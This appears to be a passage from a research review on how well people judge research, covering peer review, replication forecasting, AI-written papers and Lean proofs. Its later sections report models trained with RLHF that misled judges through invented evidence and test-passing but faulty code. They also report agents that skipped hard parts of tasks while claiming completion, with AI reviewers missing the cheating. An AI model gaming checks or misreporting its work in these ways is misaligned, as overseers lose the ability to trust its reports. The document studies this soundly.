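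The filters removed most of the difficult cases. After discussion, the researchers expressed 353 preferences between proposals for the same question. They were strongly confident about 65 of these, and only 19 of the 65 also had a two-point gap. The 77% therefore supports a limited version of the claim that research taste can be judged. Researchers can agree on some large differences in quality, and their confidence partly indicates which ones. But this doesn't show that they can choose between two proposals a laboratory would seriously consider. Half of the 50 proposals in the final set received only a 1 or 2 from the researcher whose preference counted as correct, and just eight received a 4 or 5. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, so the test partly measures how well a model can predict that person's preferences.

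The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the preferences. Almost all the others scored within the range that random guessing could produce. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting. Some of the models' errors came from giving weight to how well a proposal answered the question, which they were told to ignore. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

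Baig and colleagues also used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements from the discussions by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6%, both found the text confusing. More careful reading and a literature search could prevent many of these. But they can't resolve the 23% that came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

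### Agreement about finished papers

Reviewers of finished papers have more information because they can see the results. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers had two independent committees review about a tenth of the submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) report the findings.

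| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Decisions that differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Difference expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The random figure for 2021 assumes that each committee accepts 22.7% of papers by lottery. The chance that exactly one of them accepts a given paper is then 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but other reviewers would have rejected about half of the papers they accepted. The 2021 total counts as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the rest.

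The committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, with only three in common. These choices also depend on how many people a paper will interest, which may be more subjective than its quality.

When two committees had disagreed about a paper, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed some of the committee leaders the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the responses, the leaders said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. In some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. Such cases are more worrying than differences of taste because they mean a whole committee can overlook a serious error.

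More recent evidence is similar. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from public review scores that new reviewers would have changed 20–25% of decisions at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. The share showed no clear trend, even though submissions grew 24-fold. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it gave 21.9%, below the experiment's 26.6%. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) draws on reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several disciplines. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, a different reviewer agreed 61% of the time. By the formula above, judges who are right about 73% of the time would agree that often if their errors were independent.

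### Are the reviewers right?

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both just accepted the papers with the most references. They would rather reviewers made different mistakes than the same ones, so that no type of paper is always rejected.

A follow-up study compared the 2014 reviewers' scores with the papers' citations seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers that could be traced. The study concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This may be too harsh, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores leaves less room for a correlation. Citations are also only a proxy for quality.

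Replication provides better ground truth for some questions. Researchers repeat a published study with new data, and forecasters predict in advance whether the result will replicate. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four such projects, covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. The forecasters answered a survey and then traded on a prediction market, where a contract paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing if it didn't, so its price roughly estimated the probability of replication. The markets were right about 73% of the findings and the surveys about 66%. Always predicting failure would have been right about half the time. The forecasters were too optimistic, with market prices implying that 63% of the findings would replicate when only 49% did.

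SCORE, a larger programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, had similar results. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 49% of 164 papers replicated by the most common criterion. Human forecasts collected in two different ways were right 76% and 78% of the time. These two accuracy figures are slightly generous, because each comes from the metric on which that method did best. Three automated forecasting methods were not consistently effective.

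People can often tell which findings will replicate, but a simple rule may do as well. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a prediction market whose starting prices depended only on the original studies' *p*-values. The starting prices were right 76% of the time, compared with 69% for the final prices, after the experts had traded.

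The ground truth also depends on how a successful replication is defined. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), thirteen definitions gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Replication also tests only whether a finding is reliable. A dull result may replicate every time, and a forecaster who can recognise reliable results may not know which ones matter.

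### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began from opposite views of expert intuition. Kahneman had studied its errors and Klein its successes, for example among firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment contains regular patterns and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead do not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts can feel confident even when the conditions don't hold.

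Some research meets both conditions fairly well. An engineer who trains small machine-learning models may see the results of hundreds of experiments a year, and a chemist often learns within a day whether a reaction worked. Mathematicians also get quick feedback when a colleague finds a gap in a proof.

Experimental psychology has some useful patterns. For example, results with very small *p*-values tend to replicate more often. But until large replication projects began, psychologists seldom found out which published results were wrong. Research on school reforms has slower feedback, and many other things change before the results arrive. The conditions are worst for judging whether a safety method will work on AI systems far more capable than any that exist, because nobody has seen a method tried on such a system.

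The same person can have good intuition about one part of a project and poor intuition about another. A biologist may see at a glance that a sample is contaminated but have little basis for guessing which of two research programmes will matter in twenty years. Peer review does little to improve such guesses because reviewers rarely learn whether the papers they accepted were right.

### Two meanings of "good research"

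People call research good either because it achieved something they wanted, such as a battery that lasts longer, or because respected people think it is good. Often both are true, but in some fields only the opinion is available. Nobody has yet aligned a superintelligent AI system, so anyone who calls research on that problem good is predicting that it will help.

Experts' opinions partly depend on each other. Researchers become prominent because others admire their work, and their opinions of other people's work then carry more weight. Google's PageRank algorithm similarly ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. A field that works this way may still be right. Its consensus is good evidence if everyone has examined the arguments and looked for mistakes, but much weaker evidence if most people are deferring to a few leaders. An outsider may find it hard to tell which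 has happened.

Newcomers with unpopular ideas are also at a disadvantage. Someone with an odd idea about superintelligent AI can't prove critics wrong with a demonstration, as the inventor of an odd-looking aircraft can by flying it, and so has to persuade the people who think the idea is wrong.

TASTE measures research taste by how well a model predicts which proposals a few safety researchers prefer. Nobody has checked whether those proposals lead to better research.

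### Judging research choices by their results

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of research taste by the results it produces. They gave people and AI models eight open-ended machine-learning problems, similar to choosing which web pages to train a small language model on. The participant describes an experiment in words, a separate AI agent writes and runs the code, and the participant plans the next experiment from the results. A run can use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. The final score comes from test data the participant never sees.

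Twenty-four experts worked on the problems, at least two on each, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its final scores were only 14% better than the best experts', so its main advantage was speed. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

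| | TASTE | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the better of two proposals | Plan a series of experiments on a given problem |
| Standard of success | An experienced researcher's preference | Score on hidden test data |
| Feedback along the way | None | After every experiment |
| Best model | Fable 5, 60% (researchers: 77%) | Opus 5.5, 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Near chance | 1.3 times as efficient as the best experts |

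The leading models differ, but that can't explain the whole contrast. As the last row shows, Opus 5 roughly matched the best experts at planning experiments but could hardly predict which proposals safety researchers would prefer. A poor score on TASTE is therefore not evidence that a model makes poor research choices in general.

The two studies can't show why their results differ. TasteVal participants can recover from a bad idea after seeing it fail, while TASTE requires a verdict in advance. TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of taste. Or the researchers' preferences may be partly wrong, in which case a model loses points on TASTE for correctly disagreeing with them. One way to check would be to carry out a sample of the TASTE proposals and see which produced something useful, although people would still have to judge what was useful.

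Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, reliable scores, which give participants the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein recommend. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. None of the experts' submissions or the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a truly new component. The experts were better than the models at telling whether a result was meaningful. The strongest began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

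### Procedures that improve judgement

A common piece of advice is to compare pieces of work instead of scoring them separately. A reviewer who is generous to everyone gives misleading scores but can still rank papers correctly. Authors judging their own papers are an extreme case. In 2021, the typical NeurIPS author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, when only about a quarter of papers got in. Yet their rankings of their own papers contain useful information. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) cites a study of a 2023 conference where adjusting review scores to fit authors' rankings gave better estimates of papers' expected review scores.

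However, comparison removes only part of the noise. In Cortes and Lawrence's analysis of the 2014 scores, differences in how generously reviewers scored accounted for about 9% of the variation. Another 46% came from reviewers' individual opinions of particular papers, which would also affect a comparison. The remaining 46% came from opinions that reviewers shared, which could include bias.

Discussion lets people correct misreadings and tell each other about earlier work. In TASTE, researchers' confident preferences after discussion agreed with outsiders' 68% of the time, compared with 57% for the average of a confident researcher's first score and a partner's. This suggests that talking does more than add a second opinion, but the samples are too small to be sure. Discussion can also make people conform. Huang cites a study in which reviewers for a language-processing conference moved towards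 each other's scores. It therefore helps to record everyone's verdict before the discussion, and to measure agreement with people who didn't take part, as Baig and colleagues did.

Judges can also set aside the cases they are unsure about, which raised agreement in TASTE but left most of the proposals without a usable verdict. Training an AI system only on the confident verdicts might teach it to avoid weak proposals without teaching it to choose between strong ones. Confidence may also reflect something other than accuracy. In the 2014 NeurIPS data, reviewers' confidence had a correlation of 0.25 with the citations of accepted papers and predicted them better than quality scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which may also attract more citations. If so, keeping only confident verdicts would favour clearly written papers.

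Baig and colleagues recommend giving judges work from their own narrow specialities, because many disagreements came from different expectations about what would happen. Specialists are more likely to know how a technique behaves. But specialists in the same area have often read the same papers and learned from the same people, so they may be more likely to make the same mistakes.

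## What happened when people judged research done by AI?

Most evidence about expert judgement comes from experts judging research done by people. By late 2026, experts had also judged a good deal of research done by AI systems, ranging from untested ideas, which are the hardest to check, to proofs that a computer can verify.

### Ideas before and after the experiment

Reviewers of an untested idea have to guess what its experiments will show. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how much reviewers' judgments change once the results are in.

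In an earlier study, experts scored ideas for research on language models and gave higher scores to ideas from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than to ideas from researchers. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of these ideas, 19 human and 24 AI, to 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

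| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored 0.8 points higher overall than the human ideas before the experiments and 0.6 points lower afterwards. The final difference could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. If the later scores are closer to the truth, the first reviewers shared a bias of about 1.3 points in favour of the AI's proposals.

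The researchers' changes did not spoil the AI's ideas. They made about three changes to each idea, whether it came from a human or the AI, and these affected details such as the choice of dataset. In six AI projects they replaced an expensive study using human raters with automatic scoring, but the result is the same when those six are excluded.

The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. The first group often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting that would be. The second group could see that it barely beat a simple alternative, that the paper lacked an obvious comparison, or that the method needed too much computing. Scores for the ideas and for the resulting papers were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among the AI's ideas, the ones that had sounded most exciting tended to produce less exciting papers.

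These findings support the claim that people can judge finished work better than they can judge a description of it. They also suggest that it is hard to pick the best of an AI system's proposals before running the experiments. Carrying out the 43 ideas took about 4,400 hours, while the 181 reviews took about 160 hours. If AI agents can run the experiments cheaply, it may make sense to try more ideas and judge the results. However, the ideas in this study were all about prompting language models. The model that wrote them is also now old, so the gap may differ for current models.

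### Papers on open-ended questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research projects. Unlike the agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision, these agents had no score to raise. Each received the central question of a strong unpublished paper, and that paper's authors graded the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

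The study based one research question on each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the numbers inside the model. The second was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. Neither question included a hint about a promising approach.

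The two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate budget for experiments, internet access, and several AI tools that review papers. Each finished a paper, and the authors rejected both.

| | Personality paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
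| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The detector agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The grader called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The personality agent picked five traits by hand, such as "cheerful" and "formal". It trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, which is nearly circular. Both graders found the writing hard to follow, even though Kirgis and colleagues had already asked the agents for a clearer version. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, so the organisers would have rejected them without review.

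According to the agents' logs, their first ideas resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had 110 hours left. Both spent less than half of their $3,000.

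The agents also made poor use of criticism. Their internal AI reviewer, which saw only the finished PDF, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. One lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

The agents did much better at engineering. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software bug. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make their papers look better. When the researchers repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software,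 most of the same faults appeared, although this agent did use real-world data.

There are reasons to be cautious about the grades. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to compare with the papers. One said that the agent's paper missed the point of the original, but added that this comment didn't belong in a review. Only one lead author drafted each review, so the study doesn't measure how often other experts would agree. Some members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace.

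The agents' AI reviewer, which had no rival paper to defend, raised many of the same objections, including the one about hand-picked traits. Its mistake was to list serious faults among minor ones. Kirgis and colleagues point out that it may reject everything, since it never saw a good paper.

This study is the most direct evidence so far that people can judge open-ended AI research. The graders had no specification of a good answer, yet they identified specific faults and were confident about them. But they had spent months on the same question, and a laboratory has little reason to delegate a question it has already answered. Both papers were also plainly bad, and conference reviewers seem to recognise bad papers more easily than good ones. The study can't show whether the graders would have caught a subtle mistake in a clear, well-designed paper. Models have also improved since then, so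 the low grades are better evidence about agents in mid-2026 than about the newest ones.

### A paper that passed peer review

Ordinary conference reviewers have less time and usually know less about the exact question. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested such reviewers with papers by The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. They submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones.

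One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short of it. Lu and colleagues withdrew the higher-scoring paper, as they had planned to do with any AI-written paper. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three ordinary submissions each had an independent 70% chance, the probability of at least one acceptance would be

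1 − 0.3³ = 97%

One success in three attempts shows that an AI system can write a paper that reviewers find acceptable when they don't know its origin, but it isn't evidence that the system writes better papers than the workshop usually receives. The topic helped, because the workshop invited papers about failed ideas and the successful paper reported a negative result.

Lu and colleagues also chose what to submit, keeping the most promising outputs at every stage. They picked the final three papers because the ideas suited the workshop, the code implemented them correctly, and the formatting was right. They did not edit the papers. They argue that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three, along with others, at a higher cost. That is true, but someone would then have had to find the three among the others. The result shows what the system can do when people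 select its work, but not what share of its papers are good, which is the *p* in the earlier formula for accepted work.

Lu and colleagues reviewed the papers themselves and concluded that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. The system's common faults included underdeveloped ideas, code that didn't do what the paper described, and inaccurate citations. Kirgis and colleagues point out that conferences don't expect reviewers to check every line, so an accepted paper may still have such faults. They also point out that a developer could submit many AI-written papers and mention only the successes, though Lu and colleagues did report their failures.

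The AI Scientist also includes an automated reviewer. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66% on papers from 2025, which could not have been in its model's training data. Human reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment also scored 66% but made the opposite kind of mistake.

| | Automated reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers rejected | 17% | 52% |
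| Bad papers accepted | 52% | 17% |
| Good share of accepted papers, if 10% of submissions are good | 15% | 24% |

Here "good" means only that the conference, or the other committee in the human experiment, accepted the paper. The last row uses the earlier formula to show how much harm a lenient reviewer does when most submissions are bad.

### Errors in the answer key

A grader can compare a physics calculation that has a definite answer with an answer key, which should make it easier to judge than a paper. But the experts who write answer keys make mistakes too, and a grader who relies on a faulty key will mark a correct answer wrong.

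Such cases become more common as AI models improve. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 40 of 1,000 problems, and a model is wrong on 20 others. Then 60 answers will disagree with the key, and the model will be right in 40 of those cases. If a weaker model is wrong on 400 problems, it will be right in fewer than one in ten disagreements, and a grader who always trusts the key will seldom reject a correct answer.

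A grader can fix this by rechecking every disagreement between the model and the answer key, which is practical when there are only 60. Rechecking won't catch a mistake that the model and the key share, because they won't disagree. It also depends on both sides being able to show their steps, as physicists can with a calculation. When an AI model and an experienced researcher disagree about which of two proposals is more promising, neither has a derivation to recheck.

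### Hundreds of proofs at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims.

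About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that none of the three withdrawn papers did. Accounts differ about who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts. The three withdrawals make up 0.4% of the 722 papers, a figure that counts only the serious errors someone had found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

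Mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid proof more than most researchers agree on their own standards, yet they still found this work hard to judge. The guide to the collection alone was about 40 pages long, and one professor found even reading the abstracts overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

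The quality of the writing also varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another mathematician could not understand a paper about one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the papers he had looked at cited other people's work better.

Bauerschmidt's reaction is reasonable for someone with a full inbox, since badly written proofs from strangers are usually wrong. But the link between good writing and good mathematics may not hold for an AI model, so a reader who judges a proof by its style may throw away a correct one.

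The collection is also harder to interpret because OpenAI selected which results to include. It gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wanted the company to also publish the problems the model had failed to solve. A list of failures would show which kinds of problem the model can be trusted with, though it wouldn't help anyone check a particular proof.

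### What a proof checker settles

A proof in Lean is a program. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms of logic. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

Proof-checking software lets people accept proofs they could never read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. The hypothesis is about the distribution of prime numbers and had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and announced the next day that it had full confidence in the proof.

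People still have to confirm that the code proves the right statement. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an AI system writes this in Lean but mistakenly defines a prime as any whole number greater than 1. The proof then takes one line, because any even number *n* greater than 2 is the sum of 2 and *n* − 2. Lean will accept it, since the reasoning is valid. A mathematician would spot this mistake at once, but a research theorem may depend on hundreds of definitions, and an error in one of them can be much harder to spot.

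Xena Project advises testing AI-written Lean code before trusting it, and said in November that nobody had yet done so systematically for OpenAI's manuscripts. One test is to check for extra axioms, which would let a proof assume the hard part instead of proving it. This takes little time because Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept an invalid proof.

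The code may also differ from the paper that accompanies it. In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and a proof in Lean code. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the paper and the code did not match. Hansen thinks the code describes a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In that case the problem is solved, but anyone who reads the paper to learn why is reading an argument that the computer never checked.

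Lean can't assess whether a theorem is worth proving, either. Buzzard set aside 23 of the 30 manuscripts he looked at without needing a checker, and formal proofs would not have made them more relevant to him. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* raises the related concern that people may not understand the reasoning well enough to build on it.

Outsiders also need access to a proof before they can check it. On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underpins much of modern physics, is mathematically well defined. Proving this is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it. Hindustan Times reports that the committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing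 it.

OpenAI at first kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five outside experts examined it. The committee accepted the proof in November but objected, in Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* had already promised better citations in future releases. Lean would accept the proof with or without citations, so the committee could notice the omission only because it knew the earlier work.

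## When does wrong research pass careful review?

In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether. They had little evidence for it, but reviewers seldom object to an assumption they share. Physicists gave up the aether only after Michelson and Morley failed to detect it in 1887 and Einstein published a theory that did not need it in 1905.

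Bowkis and colleagues use physicists' belief in the aether as an example of systematically wrong judgement, which makes fuzzy tasks hard to supervise. Physicists corrected the mistake because they could run experiments that exposed it. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, have been slower to find their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety research is in a worse position than either field, and that handing it to AI agents could produce a convincing but false case that a dangerous model is safe. Deliberate sabotage by the agents would add to the danger, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

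### From a shared mistake to a false assurance

Imagine a company that uses its current AI agents to study its next model. People and agents collect evidence and combine it into an overall safety assessment, in this case an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't covertly pursuing goals of its own. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. The argument goes as follows:

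1. The assessment has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If a company rates a hundred models 99% safe, about 99 of them should be safe.
2. Making the assessment involves at least three hard-to-supervise judgments: how much laboratory measurements reveal about real behaviour, how far the pieces of evidence depend on each other, and which lines of research deserve more work.
3. People make systematic mistakes in these judgments. An AI system trained on their verdicts will make the same mistakes, and reviewers with the same blind spots will miss them.
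4. Mistakes in AI research are likely to be even harder to find than mistakes in human research.
5. In most fields, later experiments or practical failures expose such mistakes. In this one, the first practical failure could be a catastrophe.
6. Agents therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and training them on human approval won't achieve that.

The plan also repeats the assessment for each new model, so mistakes can accumulate. If each assessment independently has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, the chance that at least one of ten is badly wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the new model will help to assess its successor, its own assessment has to cover both its behaviour and whether people will be able to judge its research on that successor.

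The first judgment in step 2 is how much researchers can learn about real use from proxies such as honesty tests. They know that some of these proxies are poor. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Developers can fix that gap by writing longer tests only because somebody noticed it.

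Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for step 4. One is that agents make mistakes no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. Any reviewer who noticed the filename would understand the problem at once. Other leaks are harder to see. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the style of an AI-written test may reveal that it is a test.

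Agents may also produce arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or rely on patterns in more data than anyone could read. And agents produce a lot of research, which pressures reviewers to hurry. Errors spread further once agents design their own measures of progress. People invented the score used in the weak-to-strong study, called "performance gap recovered", and could see when agents were gaming it. If an agent invents the next score and it has a hidden flaw, the flaw will affect all the research that optimises that score.

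### What training removes and what it leaves

Training on human feedback removes the errors that people notice. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors in a project, ten of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and ten of a kind they catch only 10% of the time. On average, the reviewers find ten errors and miss ten. Now suppose training reduces the first kind to one error and doesn't change the second. The reviewers then find about two errors and miss about nine. The work seems much better to them, although nearly as many errors get past them as before.

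Training could also add hidden errors if a convincing wrong answer is easier to produce than a right one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary training with a reward. They used two small models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about a passage of roughly 3,800 words by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs.

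Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading task. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The ground truth came from people without a time limit, who had either answered the reading questions or written an average of 34 tests per programming problem.

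For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated the judges. Judges in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests.

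| | Reading, specialised reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the judges' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judges' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Rise in the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted | 24.1 points | 23.5 points | 18.3 points |

The judges approved more of the outputs than before training, but the outputs were correct hardly more often. With the specialised reward, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Random mistakes alone can't raise the error rate above 50%, so something in the trained model's arguments was leading the judges towards the wrong answer.

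The judges' comments suggest why wrong work passed. The reading model quoted selectively, made up evidence, and gave consistent but false arguments. The programming model wrote code that passed all the judges' tests but failed on harder inputs. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for.

This experiment is better evidence about hurried review than careful review. Nobody can read 3,800 words properly in three minutes, and a model rewarded for passing two easy tests will learn to pass easy tests. The models are also very small by current standards. But more time would not help a judge who keeps writing the same simple tests, and the researchers did not intend to produce a misleading model.

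They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at recognising when a model with a planted flaw was writing faulty code, but it did no better than chance on these models. Sam Marks had listed the same risk for his own proposal: tools that find planted flaws may miss natural ones.

### Unfinished work that looks finished

Ryan Greenblatt describes a more everyday version of the problem in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that on large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly skipped parts and then reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the trickier parts, especially when nobody could tell at a glance whether they were done. Its reports often listed many completed steps, sometimes with check marks, and typically played down what was missing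 or didn't mention it. Some had a limitations section that touched on an omission, but generally didn't make clear that the model had skipped that part.

In one case, Greenblatt asked for a small research project that included reproducing a published paper, and the model left out substantial parts without reporting it. When he asked models directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically answered at once that they hadn't. Asking this can therefore reveal a lot, but a busy reader has to remember to do it.

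AI reviewers often missed these problems. Some accepted an agent's excuses, such as calling a missing part "future work". Occasionally a reviewer missed the exact form of cheating that its instructions described. Greenblatt also found that a reviewer's rating could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. Keeping only the highest-rated runs would then select for cheating.

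This is one person's account, and Greenblatt says his use is unusual in that he gives agents very hard tasks and leaves them to work alone for a long time. He doesn't think the models intended to deceive him, and he often can't tell a lack of ability from a habit of overselling. He gave about a 70% chance that these particular problems would be much reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the result.

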